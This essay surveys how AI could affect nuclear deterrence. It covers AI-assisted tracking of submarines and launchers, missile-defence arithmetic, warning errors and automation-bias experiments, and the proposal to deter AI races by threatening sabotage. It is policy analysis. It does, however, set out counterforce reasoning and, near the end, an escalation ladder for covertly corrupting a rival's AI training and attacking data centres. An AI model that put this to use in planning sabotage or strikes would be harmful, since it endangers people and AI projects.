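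Two of his assumptions matter a great deal. He expects the United States and its rivals to improve their sensors at roughly the same pace, whereas Pimpale's scenario depends on one side pulling far ahead. He also focuses mainly on tracking submarines through a long crisis or war, but Pimpale imagines a surprise attack in peacetime, with most of the fleet in port. If only three submarines are at sea, a 95 per cent chance of sinking each one gives an 86 per cent chance of sinking all three. A state that fears such an attack can keep more submarines on patrol, although that costs money and wears out crews.

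### Decoys on land

AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers than submarines. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American intelligence probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so a program could learn to recognise them from the many pictures available. AI could help an attacker even without giving a launcher's exact position, because narrowing the area where it might be reduces the number of warheads needed to bombard that area.

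A state can cheaply make its mobile launchers harder to target. Winter-Levy and Lalwani list nets over roads, decoy vehicles, fewer radio transmissions and faster driving, which enlarges the area an attacker has to hit. A defender could also jam satellites, or use AI to plant false information in the channels that American intelligence monitors. Most of these measures do not require AI as good as the attacker's. If a state builds four convincing decoys for each of 100 launchers, the attacker faces 500 apparent targets.

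The best-known attempt to hunt mobile launchers went badly. During the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers over 43 days. Aircrews reported destroying about 80, and special forces claimed about 20 more. According to the official air power survey, which Loss quotes, investigators could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single launcher. Most, and perhaps all, of the objects the aircraft hit were decoys, tanker trucks and other things that looked like launchers to a sensor.

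Iraq did this even though its opponent faced little resistance in the air. But the aircrews of 1991 had neither today's radar satellites nor software that can compare thousands of images, so their failure is better evidence of the value of decoys than of how a search would go now.

### Cutting the chain of command

An attacker that cannot find every weapon might instead try to stop the order to fire. American nuclear command and control consists of more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command centres and radio links. AI could help an attacker track mobile command posts on the ground, aim at those in the air, or break into computer networks. But some parts are very hard to destroy however good the attacker's information is. China, Russia and the United States have command bunkers at least 700 metres down in solid rock, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large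 nuclear weapon.

Winter-Levy is least sure that retaliation would stay secure against cyberattack. Governments already guard nuclear command networks more closely than almost any others, run several separate ones, and will use AI to find weaknesses in them. An attacker would probably need access for a long time, and a victim that discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker also could not safely rehearse on the real network. It would have to practise on a model, whose accuracy would be limited by what the attacker knew about some of the most secret systems in the world.

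Even an attack that killed a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order the commander to fire. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, to launch its missiles if an attack killed the leadership.

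*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also doubts that an attacker could silence a rival's command completely, but considers it more realistic to cause confusion lasting minutes or hours. The attacker could use that time to hunt down weapons it had missed, so it would no longer have to hit everything at the same moment, which is one of the hardest requirements of a disarming strike.

### How many interceptors one missile requires

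The last way to prevent retaliation is to shoot down the missiles. After a missile's engine stops, its warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, often among decoys that are hard to tell apart from it. Orbital interceptors such as those Pimpale proposes would avoid much of this problem by hitting the missile while its engine is still burning, but current missiles burn for only three to five minutes.

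The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) calculates how many interceptors this would take against North Korea alone. A single Hwasong-15, a liquid-fuelled missile that burns for 289 seconds, would require at least 400. A single Hwasong-18, which uses solid fuel and burns for about 170 seconds, would require at least 1,600.

Both figures assume that the interceptors fire almost automatically. Allowing 30 seconds for someone to decide raises them to 500 and 3,600. Against ten Hwasong-18s launched together, the defender would need about 16,000 interceptors, or 36,000 with the 30-second delay. These estimates assume that every interceptor works and that North Korea uses no countermeasures, and the defense would still leave Alaska and some northern cities undefended.

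Pimpale's own estimate, 10,000 interceptors in orbit for each missile, is higher still. His case depends on making the interceptors extremely cheap. Using older price estimates, the American Physical Society found that an attacker could add a missile to a salvo for about $20 million, and that a defender would pay roughly 1,000 times as much to match it. According to the study, cheaper launches could cut the defender's costs by a factor of ten or more, but a tenfold cut would still leave a ratio of about 100 to 1.

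The weight of the interceptors limits how far this ratio can fall. The study assumes about 600 kg for each interceptor and the equipment that supports it in orbit, so the 1,600 needed to stop one more Hwasong-18 would weigh 960 tonnes. At the $100 per kilogram that Pimpale expects, launching them would cost $96 million, nearly five times the price of the missile. Elon Musk has forecast an operating cost of $20 per kilogram for SpaceX's Starship rocket. At that rate, the launches alone would cost $19 million, about as much as the missile. Even if AI made the hardware almost free, the defender would still have to spend at least about as much as the attacker, unless AI also made the interceptors much lighter or faster.

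The ratio may overstate the defender's problem for two reasons. First, a rich state can afford to outspend its rival. The United States, with an economy 15 times the size of Russia's, could bear a ratio of five to one more easily than Moscow could, but it has no such margin over China. Second, the defender needs the extra interceptors only for missiles fired together. Orbital motion brings new interceptors into place within about 200 seconds, so missiles launched further apart than that count as single launches. A force that has just suffered a first strike may find it hard to coordinate a salvo, although one submarine can fire many missiles in quick succession.

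*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about Russia and China, whose missiles the physicists did not analyse. Stein, Lewis and Lair call space-based interceptors expensive and brittle, and say both countries could easily develop effective countermeasures. Either country could also bypass the interceptors by delivering nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can reportedly travel thousands of miles, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention that states could smuggle weapons into enemy territory in advance.

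A shield also takes a long time to build, and the country building it cannot hide the work. The American Physical Society estimates a decade or more from design to completion. The Trump administration has set a timeline of about three years for Golden Dome, but even three years would give a rival enough time to add warheads or sabotage the unfinished system, according to the essay *Second Strike*.

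### Whether partial successes add up

Winter-Levy and Lalwani show that each of the three routes would probably fail by itself, but an attacker who combined them might still succeed. If the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each mobile launcher, one in 100 would survive on average, and a modest missile defence might stop its single missile. A surviving submarine would still overwhelm that defence, so the success of a combined attack depends mainly on finding the submarines.

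How much damage a leader would accept is a political question. Most academics think an attacker that destroys 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons has gained little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate it. American governments, however, have long seen value in being able to destroy part of an enemy's arsenal, because they regard losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. Strategists call this damage limitation. American threats to escalate may also be more believable if the enemy thinks American losses would be smaller.

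AI can lower the harm from striking first, L1 in the earlier calculation, long before it eliminates that harm, and in a crisis a partial reduction may be enough to prompt a first strike. Loss warns that leaders who believe a nuclear attack is imminent might see a "good enough" counterforce capability as a reason to strike first.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also considers how a state with a large lead could weaken a nuclear rival without attacking it. The state could build up overwhelming conventional forces and demand one small concession after another, none of them worth a nuclear war. But nobody can reliably predict which demand will be too much for a government that fears for its survival or honour, so this strategy still risks nuclear war.

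### Trusting a system nobody can test

Lalwani asked the 80,000 Hours audience to imagine telling the president that an AI system could locate every Chinese nuclear weapon. Even if this were true, the president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, and then order an attack with hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief. There would be no trial run, because a realistic rehearsal against Chinese forces could look like the start of a war.

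This makes a reported probability less useful than it seems. Engineers can test a sensor against their own country's submarines or models of foreign ones, but not against countermeasures the enemy has kept secret for wartime. An honest adviser who reported a 99 per cent chance of success would have to add that the figure assumed the enemy had no such countermeasures.

Winter-Levy adds that leaders have held back even with a much clearer advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, but it did not attack the Soviet Union. American leaders doubted that the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear strike, and they did not want another war. This is a single case, and the United States had too few bombs, which were too hard to deliver, to count on a quick victory. Still, it suggests that a government able to disarm its rival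 would not necessarily do so.

### If AI moves faster than rivals can respond

Most of these arguments rely on the rival having time to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept this and say that very rapid AI progress, with systems going from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, "could really change the calculus". In their account, a state's weapons become vulnerable for a time if a rival turns AI progress into a military advantage faster than that state can adapt. This could happen even at a moderate pace of AI progress if the state's government was slow to act.

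The most dangerous advances may be those that rivals cannot see. Filling the sea with sensors or launching thousands of interceptors would give rivals warning, but they might not notice if a country suddenly became much better at interpreting the images and signals it already collects. Such an improvement could quickly expose mobile missile launchers, and AI-assisted cyberattacks could threaten command networks without any visible build-up. Submarines would be safer, because finding them would probably require new sensors as well as new software.

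Winter-Levy expects some obstacles to remain even then. He cites an argument by Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, that some of the necessary calculations may be too hard for any computer, although Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Armed forces would still have to test the technology, retrain people and rewrite their plans, which usually takes much longer than inventing it. He thinks it is impossible to know how long these delays would last.

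Winter-Levy and Lalwani, like Pimpale, expect states that fear for their deterrent to enlarge their arsenals and make their weapons quicker to launch. Such states might also drive their mobile launchers faster, or let launch crews decide when to fire, which would give an enemy fewer messages to intercept. These measures could help a state retaliate, but they also make accidents and unauthorised launches more likely. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are especially worried about countries with fewer resources and less experience of managing nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan.

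## The case that the main danger is error and speed in warning and command

Governments find it easier to promise that AI will never make the launch decision than to limit its other uses. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and just over half of the nuclear-armed states have made similar statements. Several analysts think these promises do not address the more likely causes of disaster. An AI system that cannot launch weapons can still raise a false alarm, distort the advice a president receives, or help plan a conventional raid that hits too close to a nuclear command post.

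Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that the main danger is error and speed in warning and command in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a paper for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Scharre and Depp argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that AI could raise or lower the risk of nuclear war, depending on how armed forces used it. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an essay in AI Frontiers, argues that governments are unlikely to hand launch decisions to a machine, but that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war through arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed. These dangers don't depend on whether anyone can find submarines, because a leader might believe for ten minutes that an arsenal was vulnerable even if every arsenal was secure.

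Accounts differ on how far AI has already entered nuclear command. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal command systems. But he thought it almost certain that AI would enter neighbouring systems, such as those for intelligence and conventional targeting. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) likewise say that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. However, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, an editorial for the Arms Control Association, Kimball (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to add AI to nuclear command as well.

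### One crisis from sensor to decision

Suppose states A and B are fighting a limited conventional war, and each keeps some nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning. One night a fuel depot in B catches fire, and one of A's satellites detects the intense heat. Software compares it with the heat signatures of known missiles and wrongly classifies it as a launch. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) points out that nobody has a large set of recorded nuclear attacks, so developers have to train such software on simulated ones. An unusual real event may resemble nothing in the simulations.

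A second program combines the apparent launch with intercepted messages and troop movements, and puts the chance of a nuclear attack at 70 per cent. The SIPRI paper notes that software may be very good at predicting where a missile will land, which is a matter of physics, and still fail to infer what an enemy intends. The 70 per cent estimate depends on both kinds of judgment, and A's officers may have no way to find out how much the fire contributed to it.

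Suppose a satellite alert suggests to leaders that an attack is likely. They look for confirmation and find an intelligence summary that agrees, not knowing that its author used a language model that drew on the same alert. Shanahan warns that errors could spread in this way through connected systems, and that leaders may not realise AI has shaped what they are reading. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command and communications, and many ordinary military networks feed into them.

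A planning program now gives A's leader a ranked list of responses. Kimball fears that such menus will omit more creative solutions. In October 1962 many of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the group took most of a week to settle on a naval blockade. A leader with six minutes to choose from a list may not think of an option it leaves out.

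Missile flight times leave A's leader between ten and thirty minutes, and checking the alarm has already used up several. Horowitz expects this kind of pressure to push people towards fast, intuitive judgment, which Daniel Kahneman called System 1 thinking. Automation bias is then harder to resist. Suppose the leader resists it anyway, does not launch, and only orders the mobile launchers out of their garrisons as a precaution.

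B has similar software, which detects the launchers leaving and raises its estimate of the chance of an attack. B puts its bombers on alert, and A's program counts this as further evidence for the original warning. Each side treats a reaction to its own behaviour as new evidence of the other's plans. Tao describes such a spiral in *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis. The players in Schelling's model of surprise attack avoid this spiral because each knows how likely the other is to attack by mistake.

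National arrangements affect how far a mistaken escalation can go. According to SIPRI, Russia and the United States can launch within minutes, while China and India typically store their warheads separately from their launchers in peacetime. The American, Russian and French systems let one leader give the order, but China may require a collective decision. Each extra step before launch gives someone another chance to notice the error.

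### Petrov's doubt

The best-known real case came in September 1983, when the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported five incoming American missiles. The system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it had malfunctioned. He later explained that a real American attack was unlikely to begin with so few missiles, and that ground radar had detected none.

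Horowitz notes that Oko used no machine learning, so the case is about trust in automated warnings generally. It is also weaker evidence than people often suppose, because Petrov could not have launched anything himself and more senior officers might also have doubted the alarm. It does not show that officers should usually disbelieve their instruments. Ignoring alarms looks like a reliable policy in the historical record because no warning system has yet faced a real nuclear attack.

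AI trained to recognise glare might have prevented the alarm that night. But Petrov became suspicious because he could see that the system was reporting implausibly few missiles, and a program that reduced everything to one confidence score might have hidden that detail from him.

Conventional forces have made fatal mistakes both by trusting automation too much and by trusting it too little. In 2003, automated tracking and identification on American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The crews' established practice was to default to the automatic settings. In 1988, by contrast, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

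### How far the flash crash resembles a crisis

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. In a joint report that September, the two federal market regulators said a sale of about $4.1 billion in stock-index futures had triggered the plunge. The seller's program set its pace by recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

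Each program followed its own rules, and none had to malfunction for this to happen. The danger came from how they reacted to one another, which no firm could have found by testing only its own software. Something similar could happen between two armies whose air defences, drones and cyber defences respond faster than commanders can follow. Armed forces want that speed. In *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), an American admiral says that AI can turn processes that took hours, and sometimes days, into seconds.

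The comparison fails at the nuclear decision, because trading programs could buy and sell without human approval, whereas a person has to order a nuclear launch and can choose to wait. In other respects a war would be more dangerous than the market. The futures exchange could pause everyone trading there at once, and the stock exchanges later cancelled thousands of the most extreme share trades. No authority over rival states could pause both sides in the same way, and a missile strike can't be undone. Kimball proposes that nuclear powers discuss automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, but each state would have to trust that its rival had installed them too.

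### Experiments on trusting the machine

Researchers have tested automation bias mostly with conventional military tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, usually saw a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong. When the recommendation came from an AI, people with the least AI background switched about 20 per cent of the time. The figure peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. These switches include changes to the correct answer, so they measure how much people relied on AI and only indirectly show how often it misled them.

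Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants, members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

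The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that algorithm aversion, meaning unjustified distrust of a machine, was far more common than automation bias. That comparison may be unreliable, because the 45 per cent probably includes many trials where the advice matched the participant's first answer and there was nothing to reject. The number of trials counted is close to the total in which an AI gave any advice in the easier rounds.

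Cadets were nearly twice as willing to switch when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, and whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. This is sensible if the description is true, but nobody can test a nuclear warning system extensively against real attacks, so an officer who responds to such assurances could be easy to mislead.

Soldiers who have to approve a strike may be more sceptical. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes work with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in which participants approved strikes more readily on the advice of human intelligence officers than on the advice of an AI system, especially when many civilians might die. The team found no automation bias. According to the abstract, which Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), the two experiments involved 2,015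 Israeli military personnel and a close replica of a real targeting system. When participants received more detailed information, the difference in approval between human and AI advice disappeared. More detail helps if it exposes mistakes, but a plausible explanation of a false alarm would also reduce the scepticism that protects against it.

In the Gaza war, by contrast, Israeli operators reportedly approved targets from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and her colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong and that the approvals reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, scepticism among individual soldiers offers limited protection, because an army can order its staff to move quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) cites a report that the American targeting system Maven lets one person approve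 80 targets an hour instead of 30, which cuts the time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds.

Tao's experiment comes closest to Petrov's situation. It put 113 people through five imaginary crises with North Korea. For each crisis, they had 25 warning indicators and under two minutes. In the last crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended striking first. Among people who had seen the AI perform well in the first four crises, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of a group with no AI and 9.1 per cent of a group that had seen the AI fail badly once.

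With groups this small, those figures mean about 11 launches in one group and three or four in each of the others. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and no group received the same bad advice from a human, so some of the effect may be deference to any adviser with a good record. Still, the result may help explain why the other studies found much less automation bias. Kahn and her colleagues cite a review which found that people make more such errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A nuclear warning system might run for years without a visible mistake, giving operators far more time to build up trust than four practice rounds. The result also suggests a simple remedy, letting operators see the system fail during training.

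### Attacks on systems with two jobs

Ford, a former US arms-control official, worries less about AI inside nuclear command than about AI in conventional war. Leaders of nuclear states at war have to win battles without frightening the enemy into using nuclear weapons. Some command posts and radio networks transmit both conventional and nuclear orders, an overlap strategists call entanglement. An AI planner that looks for the fastest way to paralyse an army may recommend hitting one of them. The enemy could then conclude that a nuclear attack had begun, or that it had to use its nuclear weapons before it lost control of them.

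Military systems commonly serve both nuclear and conventional purposes. American early-warning satellites watch for both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. A cyberattack on such a system can leave the victim unsure whether its nuclear forces are the target, even without an explosion. The SIPRI paper gives the example of an AI-assisted attack on a space system that supports both kinds of forces. The victim would probably use AI to detect such intrusions, and Ford points out that mistakes in either direction would be dangerous. A false alarm could provoke a nuclear response, while a missed attack could leave the state unable to retaliate.

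Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use, but Russia has not used nuclear weapons in response. This is some evidence that governments can tolerate attacks on parts of their nuclear forces. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia did not have to fear that the drone attacks were preparation for a Ukrainian nuclear strike.

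The May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan is a harder test because both sides had nuclear weapons. Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons, but doesn't name the target. On 10 May India struck several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, which is close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, the body that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Another base, at Sargodha, is near the Kirana Hills, where outside analysts suspect Pakistan stores nuclear weapons. India's air force denied hitting the hills, and the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no radiation release from any Pakistani nuclear facility. Kimball's description is therefore accurate only if it includes air bases that are near nuclear sites or whose aircraft might carry nuclear bombs.

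Pakistan's military announced that day that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use. The defence minister soon denied that any meeting was planned, and a ceasefire followed within hours. The episode shows that one nuclear power may strike very near another's nuclear command during a conventional fight, and that the country attacked may respond by hinting at nuclear use. We can learn much less from it about AI, since there is no public evidence that software chose those bases. A program that ranked targets by their conventional value might well have chosen them too, and might have lacked information about the nuclear command nearby.

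### When a third party starts it

An article in War on the Rocks compares AI-enabled crises, including those between India and Pakistan, to a game of chicken with several players, some of whom may want a collision. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, revives a Cold War fear that a third party would deliberately provoke a war between two nuclear powers. Strategists then pictured a small nuclear state trying to draw in the superpowers. Johnson thinks AI could let groups without nuclear weapons provoke such a war by tampering with warning systems or fabricating evidence.

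In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then said the story was false. Asif was defence minister again during the fighting of May 2025, when a similar fake would have been far more dangerous. Shanahan expects adversaries to use forged audio and video of leaders in a crisis, and to target the military's own communications with disinformation.

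In the 2016 case, a minister was fooled but no forces moved. To start a nuclear war, a hoaxer would probably have to deceive several separate sources within the same few minutes, because a forged speech would not make missiles appear on radar. Johnson accepts that attacking warning satellites or radars would probably be too difficult for less sophisticated groups today. The risk is greater if governments connect those sources through the same AI systems, because one successful deception could then appear to be confirmed by several sources.

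### What better warning would change

Horowitz doubts that armed forces will be as careless as these scenarios assume, because militaries want weapons that work and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. He also thinks AI could give leaders more time to decide. If software recognises a launch sooner, people have longer to judge what it means.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several tools that could help prevent false alarms. Northrop Grumman, an American arms company, has been developing software that removes false missile tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or spot odd readings that point to a broken sensor. Technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms.

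However, fewer false alarms do not always make a mistaken war less likely. Suppose that on any day of a crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the rival is preparing to attack. A warning system catches every real preparation, but also gives a false alarm on one day in 100. Over 1,000 days it produces about ten false alarms and one true one, so a given alarm has about a 9 per cent chance of being real. If AI removes nine out of ten false alarms, about one false alarm and one true one remain, so the chance that an alarm is real rises to 50 per cent.

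A leader with the 15 per cent threshold from the earlier example would have waited through every alarm from the old system. With the new one, the same leader strikes first each time, once correctly and once by mistake. By the leader's own reasoning this is an improvement, because the strikes are worth the risk. But the rival now has to fear a mistaken attack that the noisier system would not have caused. If the threshold were still 60 per cent, the leader would wait under either system, and the new one would only mean fewer false alarms. Better warning is therefore safest where neither side would gain much by striking first.

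Horowitz expects governments that are confident in their second-strike capability to avoid risky automation because they have little need for it. He thinks vulnerable governments, such as those of North Korea or Pakistan, may find it more tempting. If so, the countries most likely to rely on AI warnings would also have the strongest reasons to act on them quickly.

Ford argues for using AI to help leaders decide. He suspects that an American president facing an attack warning would have only a limited set of prepared strike plans. If the president wanted to spare certain targets, staff would have little chance of drawing up a new plan and estimating the civilian deaths within minutes. AI might do both, leaving more room for moral judgment than the present system does. Kimball, by contrast, expects software to narrow a leader's choices. Much would depend on whether the tool answers the president's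 questions or presents its own ranking of the options, and on whether those options include waiting.

### Uses that both sides could accept

Some uses of AI attract little opposition. Shanahan, who wants great caution about nuclear command, sees clear value and minimal risk in AI for warhead design, weapon safety and security. AI that looks for faulty sensors should also be acceptable to both camps if it cannot silence an alarm on its own. Scharre and Depp report that work continues on AI to protect nuclear command networks from hackers. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends investing in AI-enabled cyber and space defences, partly to make those systems less tempting targets.

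The two sides could probably agree on AI that filters missile tracks if officers can still see the raw data and have a second source that uses different software. The SIPRI paper recommends this kind of cross-checking, and Horowitz wants operators to learn what their systems get wrong. AI that predicts an enemy's intentions is more contentious. Shanahan does not trust today's language models with intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions, and wants staff to disclose any use of them in assessments that support nuclear planning.

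Ford goes further than most supporters of AI in one case. He sees some logic in letting AI select and attack the enemy's remaining nuclear weapons on its own once a full-scale nuclear war has begun, because speed would then matter more than judging the enemy's intentions. Shanahan would keep every launch decision with humans. Even in Ford's case, someone would have to decide that such a war had begun before switching the system on, based on the same fallible warnings.

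## The case for deterring an AI race by threatening sabotage

Governments might also go to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage through AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using this danger to create stability, through an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Under MAIM, states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and because every state would expect this, none would make such a bid.

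*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterring a race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The most alarming sign of such a race would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. The paper gives the example of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person and that its owner copies 10,000 times. A decade of progress might then take a year. A rival would have reason to fear this, because the developer could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and everyone would be in danger if it didn't.

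Hendrycks and colleagues expect a worried state to move through roughly these steps:

1. Its spies find out what the rival project is doing.
2. Its hackers or recruited insiders secretly spoil the training, so that the finished model performs badly. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.
3. It openly attacks the power or cooling of data centres through computer networks.
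4. It attacks the data centres physically, which they think will probably be unnecessary.
5. It threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, or widens the conflict.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage should produce stability because rivals can easily disrupt a state's bid for AI dominance. A state that expects its project to fail has little reason to start a race, and no one has to negotiate a treaty first. The paper says that it describes the position the leading AI states are already in and that it does not advocate attacks.

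To maintain the arrangement, states would have to keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage, just as the superpowers limited missile defences during the Cold War so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell one another which steps they would take, and to build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also suggest that AI inspectors could examine a project and report only whether it was breaking the rules, without revealing its secrets. The standoff might eventually end with states developing AI more slowly, supervising it jointly and negotiating how to divide the benefits.

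The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently. Nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that has already happened, whereas sabotage works mainly by denial, and the saboteur has to judge from intelligence reports when to act, before the rival has done any harm. Since companies are already automating their research, a state that wanted them to stop would have to rely on compellence, which means forcing them to give up something they have already started, rather than deterrence.

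### Why a state might fight over a breakthrough

War is wasteful, so two governments that both know how a war would end should be able to agree on a similar division of what they are disputing without fighting. The political scientist Robert Powell explained in 2006 how a shift in power can prevent such a deal even when both sides have complete information. Patell and Guest (2026) cite this work in *Demonstrating Restraint*, their study of how the United States could reassure rivals that fear its AI.

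Suppose states A and B dispute a good, such as influence over a growing region, that is worth 100 now and 1,000 later. If A fights today, it wins 60 per cent of the good for both periods and loses 50 in the fighting. War is therefore worth 0.6 × 1,100 − 50 = 610 to A.

Now suppose that B is certain to make an AI breakthrough that will cut A's later share to 10 per cent. B can offer A the whole of the present good, worth 100, but A will get only another 100 later. Peace is worth at most 200 to A, so A fights.

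A and B could both do better than war. If B left A with 610 in total, B would keep 490, more than the 440 it would get from war before subtracting its own costs. But A would have to receive most of its share later, when B would be strong enough to break its promise. This commitment problem arises even if B now intends to keep its promise.

| Situation | Peace is worth at most | War is worth | A's choice |
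|---|---|---|---|
| B's breakthrough is certain and war costs A 50 | 200 | 610 | Fight |
| B's breakthrough has a 10% chance and war costs A 50 | 650 | 610 | Wait |
| B's breakthrough is certain and war costs A 500 | 200 | 160 | Wait |

The second row assumes that without a breakthrough A keeps 60 per cent of the later good. A then expects 0.9 × 600 + 0.1 × 100 = 550 later, plus up to 100 now. If the losses from war stay at their original level, A fights once it thinks the chance of a breakthrough exceeds 18 per cent. In the third row the breakthrough is still certain, but B can retaliate so heavily that A does better to accept its decline. In both peaceful cases B has to leave A more than 60 of the present good to avoid war, so B could still provoke one by being greedy.

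Under MAIM, A could use sabotage instead of war and lose less by doing so. If a cyberattack could prevent the breakthrough at a loss to A of less than 50, A would have no need to invade. The argument for MAIM therefore depends largely on whether sabotage would work and whether A's losses from it would stay small.

### Where to draw the line

Research becomes automated by degrees, with no single event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a wide spectrum of automation. At one end are routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, for which Anthropic, the AI company he runs, has used models for years. At the other end, models would build their successors with no human involvement or understanding. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

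Rivals would find it hard to choose a point on this spectrum at which to attack. By METR's estimate, at least one American company has already reached the point where AI substantially speeds up AI research, and nobody has bombed its data centres. Rivals could instead wait until AI research involves no human researchers at all, but a foreign intelligence service may struggle to tell when humans have stopped contributing.

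In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics by arguing that stabilising measures can turn the impulse to sabotage into deterrence. A vague red line might be enough, since a developer approaching it cannot know when sabotage will begin. But sabotage, unlike the danger on Schelling's slope, depends on a rival's choice, so the developer may suspect a bluff.

Secrecy weakens the warning further. The best covert sabotage looks like an engineering fault, so a company whose model turns out badly may blame its own staff and try again. To deter the next attempt, the saboteur would have to reveal what it had done, which would expose its methods and give the victim a reason to retaliate.

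### Finding the project and stopping it in time

The largest AI data centres are hard to hide and impossible to move. A state could bury one, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. A rival could spend those extra years recruiting insiders or sabotaging the site.

This answer works well for a single giant project, but less well for research spread over many ordinary data centres. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that AI advances come from small laboratories and computing clusters, whereas nuclear weapons require a large physical industry. A satellite analyst looking at a data centre also cannot tell whether its machines are answering customers' questions or designing a new model.

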